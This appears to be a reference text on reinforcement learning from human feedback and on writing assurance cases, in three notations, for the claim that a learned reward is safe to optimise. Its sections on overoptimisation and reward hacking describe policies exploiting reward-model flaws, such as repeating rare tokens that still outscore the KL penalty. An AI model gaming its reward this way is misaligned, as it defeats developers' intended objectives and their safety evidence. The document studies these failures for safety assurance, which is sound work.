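# Assurance cases and defeaters for the claim that a learned reward is safe to optimise

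## Learned rewards and the idea of a safety case

A learned reward is a score that one machine-learning model gives to another's output, after training on examples of which outputs people (or other AI systems) judged better. Developers of large language models train them to give answers that score higher. A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers have long written safety cases for systems such as nuclear plants and aircraft, and in 2024 researchers began to propose them for the most advanced AI systems. The two subjects developed in separate literatures, but both are relevant when a developer has to justify training a model against a learned reward.

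### Training on a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. For some tasks, a person can write the reward as a rule. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. Nobody knows how to write a rule like that for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead collects people's judgements of answers and fits a model to them.

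The classic recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. OpenAI first trained a language model on roughly 10,000 worked examples, so that it would answer questions instead of continuing the text. It then collected comparisons between answers to about 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on them. Finally, it trained the language model against the reward model's scores, using about 31,000 prompts. Current recipes have many more rounds, but the last two steps are still recognisable in them.

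Suppose someone asks a language model how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The model writes two replies. One is warm and detailed, with numbered steps, and the other is just two plain sentences. A labeller reads both and picks the first. Developers ask labellers to choose between replies because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, people often find it easier to compare replies than to score them, and do so more reliably.

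The reward model turns a large number of such choices into a scale. It is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer at the end that outputs a single number. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the reply that the labeller chose, $y_r$ for the one the labeller rejected, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of reply $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

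$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the comparisons, which makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the model. The term for the wine-stain comparison is 0.31 if the reward model scores the warm reply one point higher than the other reply, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

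The formula uses only the gap between scores. Adding five points to the score of every possible reply to the wine question would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself, and no developer can declare that replies above some score are safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a reward model should be assessed by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, its calibration (whether its 73% predictions come true about 73% of the time) and its downstream results. A single scale also forces every set of replies into a ranking, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that it therefore cannot represent circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Such preferences can arise when labellers with different tastes are pooled.

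With the reward model in hand, developers turn to the language model. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning it is now the *policy*, written $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes reply $y$ to prompt $x$. A frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

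The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so the first term is the average score over prompts from the training set and replies that the policy writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the replies that the policy now writes. It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows large when the policy favours replies that the reference policy would almost never have written. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalised, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy to raise its score.

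This problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states (with a different letter for $\beta$):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy, in other words, is the reference policy with each reply reweighted by its score. In the shirt example, suppose that only the two replies exist, that the reference policy writes the warm one 20% of the time and the plain one 80%, and that the reward model scores them 2 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the warm reply's probability rises to about 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 99.98%. Lowering $\beta$ turns a one-point preference into a near certainty, even though the scores and the labeller's opinion stay the same. (In practice, training only approximates this solution.) The developers' *intended objective* was presumably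 good advice about stains, but the reward model was trained only on which advice a labeller preferred, and nobody tested that advice on a shirt.

### Which rewards count as learned

Human labellers are now one source of reward among several. Lambert puts the price of a single human comparison at a dollar or more in 2026, against less than a cent for one from an AI system, so AI feedback has become routine. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle, and developers then train a reward model on those picks in the usual way. In other set-ups, a language model grades answers directly, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria include that the response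 contain exactly five distinct artefacts and that it convey a sense of intrigue. A third kind of reward comes from automatic checks, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one.

For a safety argument, it is useful to call a reward learned if its score depends on something a model picked up from judgements. Reward models trained on human or AI comparisons clearly qualify. So do AI graders, with or without a rubric. A rubric fixes what the grader should look for, but the score still depends on a trained model's judgement of whether, for example, a paragraph conveys intrigue. Lambert notes that developers train the leading language models extensively for this sort of judging. A program that compares two numbers is not a learned reward. A policy may still find an unintended way to pass its check, but there is no model that could have learned the wrong lesson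 from its labellers.

Training runs often combine learned rewards with automatic checks. The last stage of training for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, for example, used automatic checks on reasoning problems and preference-trained reward models for general requests. A developer who says a run used "verifiable rewards" may therefore be describing only part of the reward signal.

### When the score and the goal come apart

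*Overoptimisation* is the point in training at which further gains in the learned reward reduce performance on the intended objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it in nearly those terms and treats it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

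Observing this requires some measure of the intended objective, and asking people to judge every output of every training checkpoint would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with one fixed reward model, the "gold" model. They trained other reward models, the "proxies", on its choices, optimised policies against a proxy, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from that starting point, and then fell. In one set of runs they varied the size of the proxy while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and the curves changed smoothly enough for them to predict the peak gold score. Because the gold model is itself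 a learned reward, the experiment shows one learned reward drifting from another, and does not establish how closely real human preferences would follow the same curve.

This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Here the policy can score well on the proxy even on entirely new prompts, while its actual performance gets worse. Lambert attributes this to a metric that "was never quite right". The usual remedy is to limit how far the policy moves. Aouad and colleagues describe the KL divergence as a budget that constrains *optimisation pressure*, or how hard the procedure pushes the policy towards high reward, and report a consensus that developers should fix such a budget in advance.

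*Reward hacking* is getting high reward by a route that the developers did not intend. Lambert describes policies that repeat rare tokens (words or fragments of words) because some accident in the reward model's training attached high scores to them. The KL penalty reduces the net reward for such behaviour but does not rule it out. Suppose the reference policy would produce a particular nonsense string one time in a million. A policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence of about 13.8, which at $\beta = 0.1$ gives a penalty of 1.4 points of reward. If the flawed reward model scores the string two points above an ordinary reply, the string still has the higher reward after the penalty.

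Many authors, including Aouad and colleagues, use "overoptimisation" and "reward hacking" interchangeably, but the distinction matters here. Overoptimisation describes the trend of a whole training run, whereas a hack is a particular way of getting reward that can appear on a small share of prompts while average quality is still improving. A developer who stops training when average quality peaks has dealt with overoptimisation but may not have addressed the hacks.

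### What a safety case is

*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on buying and running equipment, quotes the ministry's standard definition of a safety case. The definition requires a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety in a particular use and setting.

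Safety cases came out of industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Assurance in such industries had largely meant following design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s called this approach into question, because a company could follow every rule without assessing the safety of its system as a whole. Safety cases make the developer responsible for that assessment. They have since spread from energy, petrochemicals and transport to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving cars.

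Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a risk below some threshold. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope specifies the conditions under which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

A list of test results lacks the arguments that connect the results to the claim that a learned reward is safe to optimise. Suppose a developer reports that a reward model agrees with labellers on 75% of held-out comparisons, that the policy stayed within its KL budget, and that two weeks of adversarial testing found nothing alarming. All three statements could be true and the training could still be a bad idea. The 75% was measured on replies that the old policy wrote, and the new policy will write different ones. The 25%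 of comparisons where the model disagrees with labellers may be close calls about tone, or they may involve dangerous requests. The KL budget is reassuring only if somebody can explain why a budget of that size is small enough. A safety case has to spell out these steps from evidence to conclusion, so that a reviewer can find the weak one.

Critics say that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this complaint and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. After investigating the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on what might fail.

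Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) took up that idea in *Safety Cases*, one of the first proposals to apply the method to advanced AI. They would have independent experts write a risk case against the system, for evaluators to weigh alongside the developer's safety case. The developer would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. It could use four kinds of argument: that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system behaves as intended even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

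Later that year, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a current model, based on the incapability argument. Their illustrative threshold is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The sketch lists the model's RLHF training under scope, alongside facts such as its number of parameters, but the argument itself is about which dangerous capabilities the model lacks.

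That choice is sensible for a case about deploying a weak model, but it leaves the training signal unexamined. Both proposals take deployment as their main example and mention decisions about training as a possible extension. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate over safety cases for frontier AI "nascent", though OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

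When a safety case is extended to training, it becomes an argument about the activity of optimising a policy against a particular learned reward, which changes the policy whose behaviour the evidence describes. The question is what a developer must show before optimising a learned reward is acceptable. Answering it requires stating the claim precisely enough for someone to attack it, then dealing with each specific reason for doubt, which the assurance literature calls a *defeater*.

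## How the notations represent claims, evidence and doubt

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on held-out comparisons, and the model scores the better reply higher in 85% of them. The developer concludes that the model is fit to optimise, meaning that training a policy against its scores would be acceptable, but three colleagues disagree.

- One of them showed experts some of the outputs that the model scores highest, and the experts rejected several.
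- Another points out that the same raters labelled the training comparisons and the test comparisons. If those raters consistently mistake confident replies for correct ones, the model can learn the mistake and the test will count it as a success.
- The last accepts the 85% but thinks it a poor guide to the new replies that training will push the policy to write.

Safety engineers have several notations for writing out an argument like this. The three that matter here are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN); Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), in the stricter form that the Assurance 2.0 method gives it; and eliminative argumentation. Each can represent the developer's argument and all three objections, but they differ in how much of this they require the writer to include.

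### Three ways to doubt an argument

Most reasoning, unlike a valid mathematical proof, is *defeasible*, meaning that new information can undo a conclusion that is reasonable now. The philosopher John Pollock, writing mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, distinguished two ways this happens. Suppose someone concludes that an object is red because it looks red. If a reliable witness says the object is blue, that is a reason to think the conclusion is false, which Pollock called a *rebutting* defeater. If it turns out that a red lamp is shining on the object, that is an *undercutting* defeater. The object may still be red, since red things also look red under a red lamp, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

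The experts' rejections are a rebutting defeater because they are direct evidence that the reward model is unfit. The objection about new outputs is an undercutting defeater. It shows that the 85% is a poor reason to think the model will judge those outputs correctly, but not that the model will misjudge them.

The objection about the raters fits neither description neatly, and writers on assurance have dealt with such doubts in different ways. In eliminative argumentation they are a separate type, the *undermining* defeater. Goodenough (2015), one of the engineers who developed the method, defines it in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* as a reason why an assertion about the evidence would be wrong. The three types of defeater therefore attack a claim (rebutting), a piece of evidence (undermining) or an inference (undercutting).

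Other authors use only two types of defeater, rebutting and undercutting. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) count inadequate evidence as undercutting, whether there is too little of it or it bears on the wrong thing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines undercutting broadly, as a reason for doubting a claim. The reference document for GSN, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), gives two inconsistent definitions of each type. Its advice to reviewers follows Pollock. In its example, someone infers that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, and the fact that the road is private undercuts the inference. However, its advice on drawing challenges reserves "rebuttal" for a challenge backed by its own argument and "undercutting" for one that points straight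 to contrary evidence. Under those definitions, the experts' verdict would be a rebuttal if the writer built a small argument around it, but would be undercutting if the writer just attached the experts' report. The working group acknowledges the inconsistency in a footnote and promises to fix it in the next version.

The three-way division is more useful for a learned reward because each type calls for a different repair. If the raters are the problem, the developer can get better test labels. If the test is weak evidence about new outputs, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, because better labels won't help and neither will raising the score from 85% to 95%. If the experts are right, the fault is in the reward model rather than the assurance case, and the developer has to change the model or give up the claim.

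### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, and a volunteer group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, now maintains it. A GSN argument is a diagram with six main kinds of element.

A *goal*, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim, and its text must be a full sentence that could be true or false. A *solution*, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. It is not a claim, so its text is a noun phrase such as "held-out test report". A *strategy*, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a group of goals supports the goal above it. The other three elements are drawn to the side. *Context* fixes the scope or the meaning of terms, a *justification* explains why the writer thought a goal or strategy appropriate, and an *assumption* is a statement the writer deliberately leaves unsupported. Context and assumptions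 apply to the whole argument below the point where they appear, but a justification applies only to the element next to it.

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. "SupportedBy" arrows run from a goal down towards its evidence, and "InContextOf" arrows run sideways. The arrows must not form a loop, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

The developer's argument has one version in the main part of this layout, and the colleagues' objections follow as challenges:

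```
Goal G1: The reward model is fit to optimise.
    Context: the prompts and starting policy for the planned training run
    Assumption: The raters prefer the replies that the developers want.
    Strategy S1: argument from accuracy on held-out comparisons
        Justification: Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a usual test
                       of a reward model.
        Goal G2: The reward model picks the better reply in 85% of
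                 held-out comparisons.
            Solution Sn1: held-out test report

Challenge to G1 (rebutting)
    Goal CG1: Experts reject some of the model's high-scoring outputs.
Challenge to Sn1 (undermining)
    Goal CG2: The test labels come from the same raters as the
              training labels.
Challenge to S1 (undercutting)
    Goal CG3: Held-out accuracy says little about outputs that the
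              policy has yet to produce.
```

The standard had no proper way to write the last three entries until Version 3 introduced a *dialectic extension* in 2021. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) connects the addition with Haddon-Cave's criticism, after the Nimrod inquiry, of bias in safety cases. The extension reuses goals and solutions as challengers, joins each to its target with a dashed arrow, and puts a cross over anything that a challenge defeats. A challenger can target any element or arrow in the diagram, including the dashed arrow of another challenge. A challenger that is a goal needs support like any other goal, so CG1 is incomplete until someone places the experts' review beneath it.

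The standard warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge a sound piece of evidence when the fault lies in how it is used. CG2 is a borderline case. If the test report accurately counts how often the model agreed with the raters, a strict reader might leave Sn1 alone and challenge the arrow between Sn1 and G2, because the problem arises when G2 treats the raters' choice as the better reply. CG3 is clearer, since the report and the 85% are both sound and the weak point is S1.

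CG3 can challenge S1 only because the developer included that strategy in the diagram, which GSN does not require. A developer may instead connect a goal directly to the several goals that support it. The standard treats the combined support of those goals as indivisible, so a critic who doubts the inference must first add a strategy to the diagram before challenging it.

The meaning of the arrows is also ambiguous. According to the standard's formal definitions, an arrow asserts that the goals below are *sufficient* to establish the one above. According to its guidance, however, assurance arguments are generally *inductive*, so the premises only make the conclusion probable. In the reward example, the inference from G2 to G1 is plainly wrong if the arrow asserts sufficiency, but it might be a weak but respectable argument if the arrow is inductive. A reviewer can't tell from the diagram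 which meaning the developer intended.

The notation also does not determine how a successful challenge affects the rest of the argument. If CG3 defeats S1, someone still has to decide what happens to G1. The standard leaves this to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text. In its worked example, defeating a strategy leaves the goal above it unsupported but not defeated. That seems right for G1 as well, since the conclusion of an undercut argument can still be true.

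### Assurance 2.0 and the gaps between claims

CAE has much the same structure as GSN under different names, with "claim" for goal, "argument" for strategy and "evidence" for what a solution refers to. Assurance 2.0 builds on CAE and is much stricter about the reasoning steps. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be *deductive*, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper claim must be true. They accept inductive steps only where strictly necessary. Their reason is that in a deductive argument "doubts have nowhere to hide", because a deductive step can go wrong only if one of its stated premises is false.

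To keep writers from improvising, the method limits them to five kinds of step, called blocks:

- *Evidence incorporation* turns an item of evidence into a claim about what it shows.
- *Substitution* supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another thing that stands in for it.
- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, for example one for each type of prompt.
- *Concretion* replaces a vague claim with a precise one.
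- *Calculation* works out a value in one claim from values in others.

Very few steps are deductive when a writer first drafts them. The writer puts the missing premise in a *side claim*, which sits beside the step and needs evidence like any other claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim that a test process is sound rests on three lower claims: the method for judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the real software. Those three do not guarantee a sound process, because something else might be wrong with it. Adding a side claim that nothing else threatens the process's soundness makes the step deductive. If nobody can yet say what is missing, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder side claim that reads "something missing here". It has no evidence, so it stays in the diagram as an unresolved gap.

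Bloomfield and Rushby also show why it helps to separate what a test found from what the finding means. In one of their examples, an analyst supports a claim of reliability by stating that a system passed a certain number of tests. Almost any system will eventually pass that many if failures along the way don't count. The analyst therefore rewords the statement to say that the system passed that many tests in a row, with no other failures, and makes the inference from test results to reliability a separate step.

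It helps to treat the 85% figure the same way. Strictly, the test report shows only how often the model agreed with the raters. It takes one further inference to conclude that the raters were right, and another to conclude that the model is therefore fit to optimise.

```
Top claim: The reward model is fit to optimise.
    Defeater 1 (rebutting): Experts reject some of the model's
        high-scoring outputs.
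    Argument (substitution): held-out accuracy stands in for fitness
        Side claim: Held-out accuracy carries over to the outputs that
                    the policy will produce.
            Defeater 3 (undercutting): Held-out accuracy says little
                about outputs that the policy has yet to produce.
        Side claim: Something missing here. (Is 85% enough?)
        Claim A: The reward model picks the better reply in 85% of
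                 held-out comparisons.
            Argument (substitution): the raters' choices stand in for
                                     the better replies
                Side claim: The test labels would expose mistakes in
                            the training labels.
                    Defeater 2 (undermining): The test labels come from
                        the same raters as the training labels.
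                Claim B: The reward model agreed with the raters in 85%
                         of held-out comparisons.
                    Argument (evidence incorporation)
                        Evidence: held-out test report
```

This is only a little longer than the GSN version, but it contains three side claims, and two of the three objections now contradict a sentence that the developer had to write. In GSN, a critic had to think of the objection about new outputs unprompted. Here the developer has asserted that accuracy carries over to those outputs and has to produce evidence for it, even if no critic objects. The placeholder also raises the question of why 85% should be enough, which none of the colleagues asked.

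The layout also shows why authors disagree about the number of defeater types. Once the writer separates Claim B from Claim A, the objection about the raters attacks the step from B to A rather than the evidence, since the test report is accurate and Claim B is true. That would make the objection undercutting. It counts as undermining only if "the evidence" means the 85% together with the developer's interpretation of it.

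Assurance 2.0 sets a higher bar for the evidence too. It is not enough for evidence to fit a claim, because it might fit the opposite claim equally well. Let $p$ be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure of the weight of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

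The measure runs from −1 to 1, and evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false scores zero. To apply it to the developer's original leap from the test report to fitness, suppose that 90% of reward models that are fit to optimise would score this well on the test, and that 60% of unfit ones would too. The weight is then (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.2. If unfit models did just as well as fit ones, the weight would be zero, however high the accuracy. These percentages are invented, and in most cases Bloomfield and Rushby advise against assigning real ones. They want the writer to ask how a bad reward model would have done on the same test.

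### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation starts with doubts about a claim, whereas the two previous notations start with reasons to believe it and attach doubts afterwards. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and published it in full in 2015. Their earlier paper, *Eliminative Induction*, sets out the underlying principle that confidence in a claim grows as its author rules out reasons for doubting it. Goodenough's later slides define confidence as "absence of doubt", and evidence supports a claim only indirectly, by eliminating doubts about it.

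Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, extracted the notation's rules from its documentation. The notation's five components are claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters and argument terminators. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless", and undermining ones with "But". Evidence is written as a noun phrase followed by "showing" and a statement, so the writer can't just put "test report" but must say what the report shows. An inference rule has the form "if P, then Q", where exactly one of P and Q is the elimination of a defeater. A rule can therefore lead from evidence to the removal of a doubt, or from the removal of doubts to a claim, but never directly from evidence to a claim.

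Because of that last restriction, the writer must say which doubt the 85% counts against before putting the developer's argument into this notation.

```
Claim: The reward model is fit to optimise.
    R1 (rebutting): Unless experts reject some of the model's
        high-scoring outputs.
    R2 (rebutting): Unless the model misjudges too many of the outputs
        that it will score in training.
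        E1 (evidence): Held-out test report showing that the model picks
            the better reply in 85% of comparisons
            UM1 (undermining): But the test labels come from the same
                raters as the training labels.
            UM2 (undermining): But the script that counted the results
                has a bug.  [Assumed OK]
        IR1 (inference rule): If the model picks the better reply in 85%
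            of held-out comparisons, then R2 is false.
            UC1 (undercutting): Unless held-out accuracy says little
                about outputs that the policy has yet to produce.
    IR2 (inference rule): If R1 and R2 are false, then the reward model
        is fit to optimise.
```

R2 was already implicit in the developer's reasoning. Stating it makes the mismatch with E1 clear, because R2 is about the outputs that the model will score in training and E1 is about a set of old comparisons. Nobody has offered an answer to R1.

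The terminators end a branch. "Assumed OK" marks a doubt that the writer takes to be obviously false, and UM2 has this mark only as an illustration. "Is OK" marks an inference rule that is true by definition and so cannot have an undercutting defeater. Neither of the rules above qualifies. IR2 would be safe only if R1 and R2 were the only ways for a reward model to be unfit, which they surely aren't, so the writer should add more doubts there.

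BlackBerry QNX wrote several assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016 using GSN and a probabilistic model, then switched to eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. The company reported that the change let its engineers doubt the structure of the argument as well as individual pieces of evidence, and that it appeared to make the case more honest. This is only one company's impression of its own work. The earlier cases had also satisfied the auditors, so passing an audit would not have revealed the difference.

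### What a writer can leave out

The vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

| What the writer records | GSN | Assurance 2.0 | Eliminative argumentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement to establish | Goal | Claim | Claim |
| Evidence | Solution (a reference only) | Evidence, plus a claim about what it shows | Evidence "showing" a statement |
| The step between them | Strategy (optional) | Argument block with side claims | Inference rule |
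| Something taken on trust | Assumption | Side claim without evidence | "Assumed OK" |
| A doubt | Challenging goal or solution (optional) | Defeater | Rebutting, undermining or undercutting defeater |

GSN is the easiest of the three notations to read, but it is also the easiest to write badly. A developer could delete S1 and all the challenges from the GSN example, and the diagram would still obey every rule in the standard. GSN also allows the developer to state an assumption in an oval without any evidence. The developer could do this with "The raters prefer the replies that the developers want", which is one of the hardest things to establish about a learned reward. The oval does at least make the assumption visible to a reviewer.

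Assurance 2.0 makes it harder to skip a step, but a writer can still meet its demands with a side claim that assumes the point in dispute. For example, the developer could make the argument deductive by adding the side claim "If a reward model is 85% accurate on held-out comparisons, it is fit to optimise". The argument would then be valid, but the reader would have no more reason to accept its conclusion without evidence that the side claim is true.

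The obvious risk in eliminative argumentation is that the list of doubts is incomplete. A case that eliminates forty doubts looks thorough even if it omits the most important one, and an author can mark an awkward doubt "Assumed OK" without arguing against it. The notation can also be tiring to read, since the reader has to work out the positive case from a series of negations.

The most important step to make explicit in the 85% argument is the one from measured outputs to unmeasured ones. Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argumentation both require the writer to state this step, but core GSN does not. A careful GSN author can still record just as much by writing out every strategy and inviting challenges to each, so a reviewer should check what the writer included before considering the notation.

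### What happens to a doubt after someone answers it

Suppose the developer responds to the objection about the raters by hiring a second panel, who labelled none of the training data, to relabel the test comparisons. The reward model scores 83% against the new labels. The developer may now want to remove the answered objection from the assurance case. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, such objections are often left out without anyone deciding to omit them, because engineers routinely question their own arguments as they write and much of that questioning stays implicit.

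In Assurance 2.0 the defeater stays. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes how a defeater can grow into a small case of its own, which either confirms or refutes the doubt and then remains as documentation for later developers and assessors. Defeaters can have defeaters too:

```
Defeater 2: The test labels come from the same raters as the training
            labels.  [Refuted]
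    Defeater 2a: A second panel, who labelled no training data, relabelled
                 the test set, and accuracy was 83%.
        Evidence: relabelling report
```

A later assessor who wonders about the raters can read the recorded answer instead of raising the question again. The record also lets assessors reopen the question. If the second panel turns out to have used the first panel's instructions, it may share the first panel's mistakes. An assessor can enter that as a defeater of 2a, and if it holds, Defeater 2 becomes active again.

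GSN can show the same history. When a counter-challenge defeats CG2, a cross goes over CG2 and its dashed arrow, and Sn1 is valid again. The standard makes it optional to keep this history in the final diagram, and it can be preserved elsewhere, for instance through version control. In eliminative argumentation, however, the eliminated doubts make up the argument, so deleting one would remove part of the support for the claim.

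When a doubt has no answer, the developer may accept it openly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems, permits this but treats the top-level claim as unsupported until the developer has dismissed or accepted every potential defeater. The second panel deals only with the doubt about the raters. The experts' rejections and the objection about new outputs are still open, so by that rule the developer cannot yet claim that the reward model is fit to optimise.

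## Stating the top-level claim and breaking it into parts

In all three notations, the developer argued for the same claim, that the reward model is fit to optimise. A reviewer could not assess that claim, because the same reward model can be safe to optimise in one training run and unsafe in another. The proxy reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments did not change during a run, but calling one "good" would have been correct only until overoptimisation set in.

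### A claim that someone could refute

The top-level claim therefore has to describe the training run as well as the reward model:

> C0: Training this policy against this reward model, with this optimiser, up to this budget, on these tasks, keeps harmful behaviour below a stated rate, and the developer stops training if harmful behaviour reaches that rate.

Take an assistant that answers questions about household cleaning, like the earlier one about red wine. Most of its bad answers would cost somebody a shirt. A few could injure them, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. With invented numbers, the developer's version of C0 might read:

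> The developer trains the March version of the assistant on questions about household cleaning, using reinforcement learning against version 4 of the reward model with β = 0.1, until the KL divergence reaches 10. During this training, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's replies would injure someone who followed them. The developer stops the run if the share rises above 1 in 10,000.

C0 names a particular policy and a particular reward model, so the developer can't reuse the case for a new version of either. A more capable policy might find high-scoring replies that the March version never would. Retraining the reward model may remove some errors and introduce others, so test results for version 4 are weak evidence about version 5.

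The optimiser is the procedure that turns scores into changes in behaviour, including settings such as β. In the shirt example, changing β alone transformed the policy. The budget sets where the run ends. Without one, the developer could keep training as long as the learned reward kept rising, well past the point of overoptimisation.

The list of tasks limits the claim to the kinds of prompt for which the developer has evidence. This limit is the easiest to break, because people can ask a chat assistant anything. Training on cleaning questions may change how the model answers questions about medicines, and this version of C0 does not cover those answers. The developer would have to widen the list of tasks or block other uses.

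"Harmful behaviour" needs a definition that two reviewers would apply in the same way. Because the claim states a rate, the developer cannot satisfy it by showing that replies improved on average. The rate also determines how much testing is enough. If exactly 1 reply in 10,000 were harmful, the probability of finding none in $n$ random replies would be $(1 - 0.0001)^n$, which falls to 5% only at about 30,000 replies. Finding no harmful replies in 1,000 is weak evidence, because a policy with ten times the permitted rate would pass that test 37% of the time.

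The last clause of C0 is a fallback in case the prediction before it is wrong. It helps only if the developer measures the rate during the run and somebody has the authority to stop it. A developer who measures every 500 steps may train for almost 500 steps past the limit before noticing. For a chat assistant, a late stop mostly wastes computing time, since nobody outside the company reads replies written in training. An agent that acts on live systems while it trains could do damage before the next measurement.

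### Five supporting claims

C0 is too broad to support directly with evidence. The breakdown below, like C0 itself, is this reference's own construction, written in the style of Assurance 2.0:

```
C0: Training this policy against this reward model, with this optimiser,
    up to this budget, on these tasks, keeps harmful behaviour below a
    stated rate, and the developer stops training if it does not.
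    Argument (decomposition)
        Side claim: Nothing else about the run could push the rate above
                    the limit.
        C1 (sound judgements): The judges behind the reward reliably
            prefer harmless replies to harmful ones.
        C2 (accuracy on tested data): The reward model reproduces sound
            judgements on comparisons kept out of its training.
        C3 (accuracy that carries over): The reward model stays accurate
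            on the replies that the policy learns to write.
        C4 (limited optimisation): The optimiser and budget keep the
            policy from favouring replies that the reward model misjudges.
        C5 (valid evidence, timely warning): Training leaves the evidence
            for the other claims valid, and monitoring reveals a failure
            in time to stop.
```

The dangerous cleaning advice could get through at any of these points. If the labellers don't know that bleach and ammonia react, they may prefer a thorough-looking reply that recommends both, in which case C1 is false. If they do know, but the reward model saw few such examples and mainly learned to score numbered steps highly, C2 is false.

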